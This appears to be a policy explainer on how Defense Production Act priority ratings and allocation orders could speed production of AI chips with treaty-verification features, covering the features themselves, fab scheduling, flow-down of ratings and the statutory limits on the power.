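# Using Defense Production Act priority ratings to manufacture governance-equipped AI chips

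## What are governance-equipped AI chips, and why would they need priority in the factory?

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Developers install accelerators by the thousand in data centers and can't train a leading model without them. A governance-equipped accelerator has built-in features, such as location checks, workload attestation or metering, that let an outside party verify or limit its use. Most interest in these chips comes from people who study international AI agreements. A government that signed a limit on AI training would want evidence that its rivals were complying, and chips are easier to count and watch than software. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists, among possible controls on chip manufacturing, a rule that new AI chips carry governance features and a check that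 they do. No company yet makes chips whose governance features meet the standard a treaty between rivals would need.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the 1950 US law that lets the President direct and support industrial production for the national defense. Under the Act, the government can put a priority rating on an order, which requires the supplier to schedule it ahead of lower-rated and unrated orders when that is necessary to meet its delivery date. If the United States signed an AI agreement and needed verifiable chips quickly, it might put ratings on the orders for them. For this to work, the Act would have to cover chips whose purpose is to verify a treaty, including designs that no company yet sells. The ratings would also have to bind the factories that hold the orders, many of which are outside the United States. And the chips would have to be worth the delay to commercial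 orders.

### What the features would let a verifier check

A location check uses response times to limit where a chip could be. The verifier runs servers at known places, and one of them sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a correct reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area, and delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Inspectors could use the check to confirm that chips declared in one country have not gone to another. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of under $1 million to set up and maintain a network of several dozen such servers over several years. The check's weak point is the private key, because anyone who extracts it can have other hardware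 answer in the chip's place, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Workload attestation is a signed report of what a chip has been running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes reports that would cover the amount of computation, the data and the training techniques without showing the auditor the model. In one version, the chip occasionally saves a cryptographic fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The data center's operator declares what training took place. Inspectors then re-run a small part of it on computers that both sides trust and compare the fingerprints.

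Metering uses a counter on the chip to add up the operations it performs, and inspectors compare the total with what the operator declared or what the treaty permits. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks each hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may barely be enough once designers add defenses against physical attack. Inspectors would also have to interpret the meter reading, because, as Scher and Thiergart note, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might declare 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, and a cheat could try to hide forbidden work in the difference.

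The same hardware can limit use as well as report on it. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only if its license is renewed periodically. Ansari summarizes a version from the research organization RAND in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its license expires.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out that similar mechanisms already stop unauthorized applications from installing on iPhones and let Google check remotely that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised. Google wants the security on its own chips to work, but under a treaty a chip's owner may be trying to defeat it, with the chip in a laboratory and a state's budget to draw on. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they doubt that existing chips would withstand such attacks.

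How strong the protection has to be is disputed, and the answer affects the schedule. Ansari argues that tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. Editing the circuits of individual chips does not scale to thousands of them, so it may be enough for an attack to leave traces that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. Such a chip would be easier to build, but it would not deal with a backdoor inserted at the design stage or in the factory. Ansari considers that the more serious threat from a state because a backdoor spreads across an entire production run.

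### From design to installed server

Engineers at a design company such as Nvidia start a new accelerator by writing a description of its circuits. They add the security features, simulate the result and turn it into a physical layout. For a treaty chip, Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors may also need to examine the design for backdoors and test randomly chosen finished chips against it, possibly several times during development. When the design is final, the company releases it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

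The factory makes masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, and uses them to print circuits onto leading-node wafers, silicon discs processed with one of the most advanced manufacturing generations. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order, which takes months. Technicians test the processor dies on the wafer and then cut them out. In advanced packaging, machines join the dies that pass to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package. After more tests, the finished package is mounted on a board, which goes into a server. The server is then installed in a data center, where an inspector could enter the chip's identity in a registry.

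Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates CoWoS, the packaging process that leading accelerators use. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Koopmanschap and Barten see this concentration as an advantage because inspectors would have only a handful of plants to watch. But it also means that governance-equipped chips join the same queues as commercial AI chips for wafers, packaging and memory, which is a problem if they are needed quickly.

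A priority rating can shorten the wait in those queues. It can act on several at once, because a firm that holds a rated order must pass the rating to its own suppliers, a duty known as flow-down. It doesn't speed up the work itself, so a rated wafer takes as long to etch as any other. Nor does it help engineers find a flaw in a security block or help convince a foreign inspector that the chip has no backdoor. If a flaw turns up after tape-out, the company needs new masks and another trip through the factory, and the rating could only reduce the wait before that trip.

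Suppose, for illustration, that design and security testing take 24 months, physical processing takes 6, and the waits between steps add up to 9, so the first chips arrive after 39 months. A priority rating that removed every wait would cut this to 30 months, a reduction of just under a quarter. If the government had ordered early and booked capacity in the ordinary way, the rating might save almost no time.

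Priority could do more once the chip works and the government wants a lot of them. A program that needs 3 million chips would wait 30 months for the last one at 100,000 chips a month, and 15 months at 200,000. This delay is still a wait for capacity, and real programs could be larger. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate of US production in 2026 of roughly 6.89 million Nvidia B300 equivalents. The units differ, so dividing one figure by the other would be misleading, but at either scale, replacing the stock under a treaty would require millions of chips.

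### How long it would take

Published estimates run from one year to more than eight, largely because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Development | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, add-on | A secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure fitted to existing chips or servers | 1–2 years | About 1 year | 1–3 years |
| Scher and Thiergart, new chips | New AI chips with stronger security | Not given separately | More than 1 year | 2–5 years |
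| Ansari | The most demanding treaty mechanisms, such as on-chip metering | 18 months–4 years | 4 years | 6–8 years or more |

Scher and Thiergart's feasibility estimates assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and their confidence in most of the estimates low. They say that research and development, which factory priority cannot shorten, accounts for most of the time in most of their estimates. For mechanisms that need new AI chips, they add the time those chips take to become a significant share of the world's computing power.

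Ansari's longer figure adds two estimates from a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues: 18 months to 4 years for leading chip firms to develop the mechanisms, then 4 years for the mechanisms to spread widely enough. The sum is 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari rounds up to "6 to 8+". This figure does not assume an emergency on the scale of 2001.

The two sources differ less on development time than their totals suggest. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 2 to 5 years includes a little over a year for replacing existing chips. Subtracting that leaves roughly 1 to 4 years for development, close to Ansari's figure, though the subtraction is crude because "over a year" is a minimum. Most of the gap is in deployment, for which Scher and Thiergart allow perhaps a year or two and Ansari allows four. Deployment time depends on how many new chips factories produce and how quickly owners give up their old ones.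 A treaty could order old chips switched off. Priority ratings could raise the share of factory output that goes to governance-equipped chips, so they would help most in the phase where the estimates differ most.

The add-on is a small secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, with both inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone breaks in. The processor can be far slower than an accelerator, so manufacturers could mass-produce it sooner, probably on older production lines that AI companies are not competing for. Workers could fit it to existing chips in the data center, which avoids the wait for leading-node production altogether. However, inspectors would first have to find those chips and get physical access to them, and Scher and Thiergart consider retrofitting less reliable than building the features into every new chip at the factory. Ansari adds that engineers still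 don't know how much performance an accelerator loses when all its traffic has to pass through a second processor. A government that chose this route would have less need for priority on leading-node wafers and more need for priority on enclosures and simple processors.

Location checks, at least weak ones, could come sooner than any of these dates. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, a US bill aimed at chip smuggling, would require location verification within 180 days. Further features such as anti-tamper protection would wait for a feasibility study and could become mandatory within two years. A location check that runs as software on chips already in use needs no new wafers, but it gives little protection against a state prepared to open the chip and extract the key.

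One argument for haste, even without a sudden crisis, is that governments can require features in AI chips only while a few companies make them. Ansari expects that leverage to fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. A lead time of six to eight years, starting in 2026, would end between 2032 and 2034. A priority rating applies only to an order, and treaty chips can't be ordered until someone has finished and tested a design. O'Gara and colleagues conclude from the long lead times that research on these mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive". The same applies to a crash program, because priority in the factory is most useful to a government that has already paid for the design.

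### Proposals to use the Act for verification hardware

Direct proposals of this kind are hard to find. The clearest is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which imagines that the US government has taken control of developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse wants such a project to keep the option of stopping and negotiating with China, and therefore recommends a separate program, perhaps at a Department of Energy national laboratory, to develop ways of verifying a treaty. The government would bring in Nvidia through a defense contract and could use DPA powers to make the company prioritize that contract.

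This proposal aims to put some of the world's best chip designers to work on verification mechanisms, and it does not discuss wafers, packaging or memory. It would move the project up Nvidia's internal list, so design work would start sooner but take as long as before. That may be more valuable than priority in the factory, because development makes up so much of the published estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of one flexible design would need about 18 months of concerted effort. It is harder to say whether a law about orders for goods and services can make a company reassign its designers than whether it can make the company reorder a production schedule.

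Other writers come close to this idea without proposing it. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* treats the Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI, but one that needs updating. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that priority-rated orders already govern the Defense Department's cloud contracts, but argues that the power exists to secure resources for national security, not to restrict other people's access to them. In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse considers using it to restrict access. The government might buy or direct so much computing capacity that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the feasibility of this is contested. An order for governance-equipped accelerators looks much more like an ordinary purchase, even if the chips, once installed, would restrict what their owners can do.

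## How does a priority rating move an order ahead of others?

Priority ratings rest on section 101 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, which lets the President require that contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others, and require any firm capable of performing such a contract to accept it. This power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not use it to hire chip designers away from Nvidia. The section also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, a broader power that officials have used much less.

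The detailed rules for industrial goods are in the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (DPAS), a Commerce Department regulation published online in the eCFR at 15 CFR part 700. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the system and last revised most of the rules described here in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

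### Who can rate an order

Before anyone can rate an order, a cabinet secretary must make the program behind it an approved program by finding in writing that it deserves support. The Secretary of Defense decides for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs and the Secretary of Homeland Security for the rest. Whether chips for verifying an AI agreement could qualify is a separate legal question. An agency with authority from Commerce then places the rated order. A company can rate its own purchases only if it has a rated order from a customer or explicit permission from Commerce or an agency with that authority.

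According to its internal order *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), the Department of Energy can place ratings itself or authorize others to do so, and a supplier must fill a rated order even if doing so disrupts earlier unrated orders. If a verification program like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, at one of the department's laboratories, won approval, it would have a buyer able to place ratings.

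Ratings have two levels, DO and DX. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. The level is followed by a symbol for the program, which has no effect on priority. For example, an order for a radar set might be rated DO-A7, where A7 stands for defense electronics and communications equipment.

The Defense Department reserves DX ratings for a short list of programs that its secretary or deputy secretary has judged most urgent. It keeps the list short partly because all DX orders rank equally, so each added program makes the rating less useful to the others, and partly because a DX order can delay other military orders, while a DO order mainly delays commercial ones. A program for governance-equipped accelerators would therefore probably start with a DO rating, which would put its orders ahead of all commercial orders but level with most rated orders for military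 electronics.

The Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has let it lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone wrote in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that during the lapse that began on September 30, 2025, agencies could not sign new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but could arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already had a rating. Congress later moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The Trump administration was still invoking the Act that October, when it planned to use DPA funding to raise fuel production, as CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. A chip program would last for years, so its managers would be wise to have a rated umbrella contract in place before any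 expiry date.

### What the order must contain, and when a supplier can refuse it

A rated order needs four things: the rating with its program symbol, a delivery date, the signature of an authorized person, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the regulation. Under the eCFR text, "immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as delivery dates. If an umbrella contract has no delivery dates, each purchase order under it must include one, and the rating takes effect when the supplier receives that purchase order.

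The delivery date determines how far the supplier has to rearrange its schedule. Buyers can't choose an arbitrarily early date, because the regulation forbids using a rating to get goods sooner than needed. It also forbids ordering more than needed, unless the supplier sells only in some minimum amount. For treaty chips, the need would probably come from the agreement. If inspectors had to have 500,000 chips in service by a certain day, the buyer could work back through installation, packaging and testing to a date for the wafers. A government that wanted the chips "soon", without a deadline, would have trouble writing a valid order.

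Hastings-Woodhouse's idea of buying up computing capacity to keep it from others also appears to conflict with the limit on quantity, if an agency used ratings to buy chips it did not need.

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. The deadline can be as short as 6 hours for an order needed to respond to a disaster and 12 hours for one needed to prepare for an imminent disaster. Wafers take months to process, so saving two or three weeks at this stage would help only a little.

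A supplier must normally accept a rated order, and it may not charge more for it or impose different terms than it would on a comparable unrated order. The government gets no discount, because a supplier may refuse any buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale and payment. A supplier may also refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, which matters a great deal for a chip nobody has made yet.

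A supplier must not accept a rated order for a delivery date it can't meet, but it must offer the earliest date it can. It can refuse the requested date because of work it has already accepted at the same or a higher rating, but not because of unrated or lower-rated work. For example, if a factory has already accepted a DO order for missile electronics and then receives a DO order for governance-equipped accelerators, it must not promise the accelerators for a date that would disrupt the missile order. Customers with the same rating therefore benefit from ordering early.

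### What happens at a fully booked factory

A supplier that has accepted a rated order must change its existing schedule only if it could not otherwise meet the delivery date. In the regulation's example, a supplier has a DX order due on July 15 and a DO order due on June 3. The DX order takes precedence only if the supplier can't deliver both on time.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a chip factory (fab) in the United States starts 30,000 wafers a month, or 1,000 a day. Each wafer takes three months to process, and commercial customers have booked every start until the end of the year. In early January, a chip company sends the fab a DO order for 6,000 wafers of a finished governance-equipped design, due on June 30.

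The fab has to accept the rated order because all its other work is unrated. To deliver on June 30, it must start the last of the rated wafers by the end of March. It can therefore leave the lots booked for January, February and most of March where they are and start the rated wafers in the last six days of March. A prudent manager would start sooner to allow for breakdowns.

Commercial customers lose 6,000 wafer starts, or six days of the fab's output. The scheduling rule ranks rated orders above unrated ones but doesn't rank unrated orders against each other, so the fab can decide who waits. It could move one customer's 6,000 wafers to the back of the queue, delaying them more than nine months because the first open slots are in the new year. Or it could start every commercial lot scheduled after March 24 six days late. Both options take the same total capacity, but the first might ruin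 a product launch, while the second would be a minor nuisance to many customers.

Now suppose that on March 1, before any of the DO wafers have started, a DX order arrives from another program, also due on June 30, and the fab accepts it the same day. If the DX order is for 6,000 wafers, both rated orders fit into March. The DO order stays on time, and the fab postpones another 6,000 commercial starts. The two orders conflict only if together they need more starts than the fab has before the deadline. A DX order for 27,000 wafers would create a conflict, because the two orders would need 33,000 starts in March and the fab has only 30,000.

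| March starts | No rated orders | DO order for 6,000 | DO order, then DX order for 6,000 | DO order, then DX order for 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DX wafers | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 27,000 |
| DO wafers | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Commercial wafers | 30,000 | 24,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Delay to later commercial lots, if all share it equally | None | 6 days | 12 days | 33 days |

The large DX order delays 3,000 of the DO wafers until April. They still rank above every commercial lot, so the fab starts them in the first three days of the month and finishes them by July 3, three days late. The fab must immediately tell the DO customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and the new date. If the DX customer had needed its wafers by July 31 instead, the fab could have started the DX wafers in April, and the DO order would have arrived on time.

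If the DX order had come on May 1 with the same June 30 due date, the fab could not have finished the wafers in time, even by delaying other orders, because processing takes three months. It would have had to reject that date and offer one in August.

Suppliers must also divert goods they are making or have finished for unrated customers if a rated order needs them. This helps little with processed wafers, because a wafer printed with one company's circuits can't become another company's chip. For wafers already in process, the fab can only let rated ones go first at each machine. But a stack of high-bandwidth memory meant for a commercial accelerator could go into a governance-equipped one if both designs use the same type, so a rating might produce results sooner for memory than for logic wafers.

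Two orders with the same rating can conflict after the fab has accepted both, for instance because a machine breaks down. The order with the earlier delivery date then goes first. If both are due on the same day, the order the fab received first takes precedence. A program that booked in January for June 30 would therefore wait behind one that booked in February for June 20.

A rated order can lose its place in line if the buyer changes the design. A change that significantly alters the supplier's schedule makes it a new rated order, dated from the day the supplier receives the change. A minor variation before production starts does not create a new order, and neither does any change that the buyer and supplier agree on. If engineers found a flaw in a security block after tape-out and needed new masks, the corrected chip would probably count as a new order unless the fab agreed otherwise.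 It would still take priority over commercial work, but the fab could not promise a delivery date that interfered with rated orders accepted in the meantime.

The government can also add a rating to an existing order. If a chip company had booked wafers commercially and an approved program then took over the purchase, the buyer could amend the order to make it rated, and it would get priority from the day the supplier received the amendment. An agency could therefore start a program with capacity that a willing company had booked years earlier.

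### How the rating reaches suppliers

A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers (flow-down), because priority at the fab does little good if the memory arrives late. The rating normally stays the same from one supplier to the next. The eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* gives the example of a firm with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system, which must put DO-A3 on its order for the semiconductors. The semiconductor maker must do the same with its own suppliers, and so on down the chain.

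For a governance-equipped accelerator, an agency would typically place the rated contract with a chip designer. The designer would send rated orders for wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and the fab would send its own for chemicals and blank wafers. Ratings also cover outside services such as testing. Each supplier has its own period for replying. If three firms in a row each took the full 15 working days to reply to a DO order, and each waited for its customer's order before sending its own, the last would reply after 45 working days, or nine weeks. The designer can avoid some of this delay by ordering wafers, packaging and memory at the same time. Ratings have no legal authority outside the United States, and most of these suppliers are abroad.

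Flow-down covers materials that go into the product or are used up in making it, as well as repair parts and operating supplies. It does not automatically cover production equipment or items used to expand a plant. A packaging company that lacked bonding machines, for example, would have to request specific authority before it could pass on the rating to get more. By default, then, a rating gives a program a larger share of existing capacity without increasing the total. Companies may also leave the rating off small purchases, under a threshold of at least $125,000, if they can get the goods in time without it.

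If a company can't buy a part in time, it must fill the rated order from its own stock. It can then place a rated order within 90 days to replace that stock, but the new order must be rated DO, even if the original was DX. This limit keeps DX ratings from spreading to orders that only replenish inventory.

If a company needs to order parts before the government signs the main contract, Commerce can authorize it to place rated orders, provided an agency sponsors the request. Officials consider, among other things, how likely the contract is, how the orders would affect other programs and whether the item has a long lead time. A company could use this to order memory and packaging for an accelerator while the final contract is still being negotiated. If the contract never comes, the company must cancel the ratings, and the government pays none of the cancellation costs.

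### What happens when a rated order stalls

Most rated orders need no further government action. When one runs into trouble, the buyer or supplier can request special priorities assistance. Under the eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance*, they submit Form BIS-999, usually to the agency that placed the order, which can pass the request to Commerce if it can't solve the problem. Applicants must show that the need is urgent and that they have made a reasonable effort to solve the problem themselves. Officials may refuse requests meant to secure a better price, a competitive advantage or delivery earlier than the rated order requires.

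Officials can help a company find a supplier, check whether an order is really urgent or settle a conflict between two rated orders. If everyone accepts a solution, BIS can record it in a letter of understanding. If not, it can issue a directive, which a company must follow and which can outrank even a DX order. In the example above, an official who thought the accelerators more urgent could direct the fab to start all 6,000 of them in March and delay 3,000 of the DX wafers. The DX program would surely object, and the accelerators' sponsors would need considerable influence in Washington to prevail. A program with a DO rating could still gain more from one well-placed directive than from a general promotion to DX.

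The penalties are small. Under section 103 of the Act, a person who willfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would not deter a company with billions of dollars in commercial chip orders. The threat of prison may deter individual managers more, but prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was willful, and a wafer can be late for many innocent reasons in a process with hundreds of steps.

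BIS can also demand information, inspect premises and issue subpoenas, and companies must keep records of rated transactions for at least three years. But in its February notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), BIS stated that it had not issued a subpoena, a demand for information or an inspection authorization in over a decade. This may be because suppliers generally comply or because BIS seldom checks. Either way, BIS has had little recent practice dealing with a large company determined to resist. Most suppliers have other reasons to cooperate, such as future government business and the Act's protection of compliant firms from customers' lawsuits.

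### Allocation orders

A rating always applies to a particular order, while allocation lets Commerce act on capacity before any order exists or across a whole industry. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* describes three types of allocation. The last column below illustrates how each might apply to AI chips.

| Type | What it does | Possible use for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived | A fab holds 6,000 wafer starts a month for governance-equipped accelerators |
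| Directive | Makes a company take or stop a particular action | A packaging plant moves some of its lines from ordinary accelerators to governance-equipped ones |
| Allotment | Caps how much of something may go to a specific use | No more than a stated quantity of high-bandwidth memory may go into chips without governance features |

The set-aside is the most interesting for a crash program because it addresses a weakness of ratings. A rated order needs a product and a delivery date, and treaty chips may have neither until their design is done. A set-aside could reserve capacity while engineers finished the design. If they finished late, though, the fab in the example would leave a fifth of its wafer starts unused every month while commercial customers waited. Commerce must give every allocation order start and end dates, which would limit the waste if officials chose them well.

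Commerce may allocate only when ratings can't secure enough supply for national defense, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to ordinary economic activity. A very large chip program might meet the second condition. The 27,000-wafer DX order in the example removed every commercial start from a month's production at one fab. Reserving a tenth of the starts at each of nine such fabs would free the same 27,000 and hurt each customer less. The regulation requires something like this, since Commerce must distribute allocation orders equitably among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. But TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, so Commerce would have hardly any other suppliers to spread the orders across.

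Commerce must also prepare a plan before allocating anything. The plan must state the objective, the suppliers affected, the percentage or quantity for each purpose, the expected effect on the civilian market and any steps to soften that effect. Under section 101(b) of the Act, the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the defense need can't otherwise be met without significant dislocation and appreciable hardship. An allotment that determined which AI companies could buy memory would very likely need such a finding. A set-aside of some wafer starts at a single fab might not, because it would leave most of the market unaffected, though a company that objected could dispute this.

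The government allocated steel, copper and aluminum on a large scale during the Korean War, but it has rarely used its allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep masks and other protective equipment in the country. BIS, which would be responsible for chips, reported in its February 2026 notice that it had not issued an allocation order in over a decade.

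That changed in July 2025, when President Trump found that copper inputs and high-quality copper scrap met the test in section 101(b) and authorized Commerce to require that some be sold domestically. On July 30, 2026, the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2026) made the same finding for a group of recoverable critical minerals. A week later, BIS published a directive that bars exports of tungsten scrap and black mass (shredded lithium-ion battery scrap) without its authorization, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026). The directive runs for a year from August 27, 2026, and BIS may extend it (Holland & Knight, 2026).

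Commerce can publish an order within a week of a presidential finding and have it in force within four weeks. But the mineral order is not a model for reserving chip production capacity. A scrap dealer can obey an export ban by not shipping. To reserve wafer starts, officials would have to specify the production process, how many starts they wanted in which months, and what the fab should do with them if the design was late. They would also need matching reservations for packaging and memory, or the finished wafers would sit in storage.

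## Does US law allow ratings for chips meant to verify AI agreements?

US law probably allows these ratings if the government buys the chips for a program with a clear military purpose. The case is weaker when the purpose is civilian or the buyers are private companies. Either way, as of early December 2026, the power to rate orders is due to expire on December 11.

### What counts as national defense

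A rating has to promote the national defense, which Congress defined in section 702 of the Defense Production Act as a list of programs. The list covers military and energy production and construction, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and help to foreign nations with their military or critical infrastructure, along with "any directly related activity". It also includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. Treaties and arms control are not on the list, so a verification program would have to qualify under one of these categories.

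Military production is the safest legal basis for a rating. If the Defense Department ordered governance-equipped accelerators for its own data centers, they would be military equipment like any other computer it buys, and the case for a rating would not depend on the treaty. But the regulation forbids rated orders for more than a program needs, and the armed forces are unlikely to need the millions of chips that a treaty might require. The military may also be the customer least willing to give foreign inspectors access to its hardware.

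To cover chips in civilian data centers, the Defense Department would have to argue that verification is a military program or directly related to one. Military planners need to know whether a rival is training dangerous models, much as they need to know how many missiles it has. The department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency already carries out arms control inspections, so verification would be similar to its existing work. A skeptic would reply that the legal category is military *production*, and that a chip in a cloud company's data center produces nothing for the armed forces.

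The argument works better for chips in the rival's data centers, because those chips give the US military information. Chips in American data centers mainly reassure the other side. The government could answer that no rival will accept inspection unless the US does too. That is persuasive as strategy, but the statute requires a direct connection, and this reasoning adds a step.

Section 702 defines homeland security with four examples related to terrorism: preventing attacks in the United States, reducing vulnerability to them, limiting the damage and recovering afterward. Because the definition uses the word "includes", the government could argue that it covers other threats, but a court would probably expect those threats to resemble the examples. A licensing feature that stopped a terrorist group from using stolen accelerators to design a pathogen might qualify, but a check on whether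 China had exceeded its training limit would be hard to fit within the definition.

Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, physical or cyber-based, whose loss would have a debilitating impact on national security, including economic security and public health. The government could treat large AI data centers as the infrastructure and the governance features as protection for them. This argument works for features that resist tampering and theft, but not for a meter that reports computation to foreign inspectors, because the meter does not protect the data center.

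Alternatively, the government could treat power grids, banks and hospitals as the critical infrastructure and AI-enabled attacks as the danger. An agreement that stopped developers from building the most dangerous models would help protect the grid. But so would many other policies, and if each of them counted as critical infrastructure protection, the term would have almost no limit.

Other headings could cover parts of a program. Chips that the United States supplied to a treaty partner might count as critical infrastructure assistance to a foreign nation. The definition makes no exception for rival nations, although export controls would be a separate obstacle. Stockpiling could cover a reserve of verifiable chips bought before anyone signed an agreement. Section 107 lets the President stockpile critical components, and a component can qualify if the President identifies the equipment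 it goes into as essential to the national security strategy. However, the stockpile would lose value quickly as newer chips came out.

### Who approves the program, and whose orders it covers

The heading determines which secretary has to approve the program. The Secretary of Defense would approve one justified on military grounds, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would approve one based on terrorism or critical infrastructure. Energy Department laboratories would likely do the verification work, but metering AI training is not energy production, so another department would probably have to approve the program. The State Department, which would presumably negotiate the agreement, cannot approve a program, and neither can Commerce, although it runs the rating system.

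Approval establishes what the ratings are for, but it also matters whose orders can carry them, because private companies buy most AI chips. Section 101(a) covers "contracts or orders" and does not require the government to be a party. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the power more narrowly, as applying to federal contracts, which is how agencies usually use it. Flow-down orders are contracts between private firms, but they normally trace back to a government purchase.

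Still, the regulation lets Commerce or an authorized agency permit a company to rate its own purchases. Past uses of the Act have also gone well beyond supplying the government. The Congressional Research Service lists prioritizing baby formula deliveries as one example.

The simplest arrangement would be for the government to buy the chips and lease them to data-center companies. The orders would then be ordinary federal purchases, and only the program's purpose would be open to dispute.

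The government might instead buy computing as a service. The Defense Department's cloud contracts already carry ratings, but a cloud company could not automatically use such a rating to buy accelerators. A company needs specific authority to extend a rating to its orders for production equipment, and servers that stay in its data center look like production equipment.

Commerce could also authorize private companies to rate their own orders for governance-equipped accelerators. The Act's text permits this, but officials would have to explain why a commercial AI company's purchase promotes the national defense. That would be easier if the United States had signed an agreement promising that its large data centers would use verifiable chips, because the order would then help keep that promise. It would otherwise look like an ordinary business expense. If Commerce authorized every large buyer,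 the ratings would begin to determine who gets advanced chips at all, which could trigger the limit in section 101(b).

### When the President must find that chips are scarce

Under section 101(b), the President must make findings of scarcity and hardship before controlling the "general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The hardship finding refers to the disruption that defense orders would cause without controls, so the controls are meant to make an unavoidable shortage more orderly.

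A large program could therefore meet the test more easily than a small one. An order for a few thousand wafers would hardly disturb the market, so the President would struggle to explain why it made rationing necessary. An order for most of the world's advanced packaging would disrupt the market far more, making rationing easier to justify.

In its overview, the Congressional Research Service treats the findings as a condition for using any Title I power. Title I includes both the priority and allocation powers, so on this reading the President would have to find that a material was scarce before an agency could rate any order for it.

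The text of the Act supports a narrower reading. Subsection (b) requires the findings only for controlling general distribution. In subsection (c), which concerns energy supplies, Congress required findings before the President could either "require priority performance of contracts or orders" or control distribution. Congress could evidently have put the same broader condition in subsection (b), but did not. Subsection (d) also requires agencies to have rules for using the powers under "both emergency and nonemergency conditions", which would make little sense if every rating depended on a finding of scarcity and hardship.

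The requirement for presidential findings in section 101(b) may not cover chip packaging. Section 101(a) lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities", but subsection (b) refers only to materials. The Act defines materials to include components and products, so the term covers memory stacks and finished accelerators. However, a packaging company that joins its customers' dies and memory arguably sells a service. Commerce could therefore claim that it may divide up packaging capacity across the industry without a presidential finding. An objector would reply that whoever controls the packaging also controls the finished accelerators. A cautious administration would make the findings anyway.

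The Act does not define "general distribution", so the answers below are inferences from the text.

| Use of the powers | Findings needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One rated government order for governance-equipped accelerators | No | It gives priority to a contract and leaves the rest of the market alone |
| Rated government orders that take most of a factory's output | Probably not, but a displaced customer could dispute it | Civilian buyers lose supply, though no official decides who gets the remainder |
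| Permission for a few data-center companies to rate their orders | Probably not | Other buyers still compete for what is left in the ordinary way |
| Permission for every large buyer to rate orders for governance-equipped accelerators | Probably | The ratings would largely determine what the civilian market receives |
| A cap on memory for chips without governance features | Very likely | Officials would be dividing a material among civilian uses |
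| A ban on selling accelerators without the features | Yes, and the findings might not be enough | This is closer to product regulation than to meeting a defense need |

The government could thus begin a program with its own purchases, without any findings, and seek findings only if it later wanted to restrict the supply of ordinary chips.

### What happens if the authority expires

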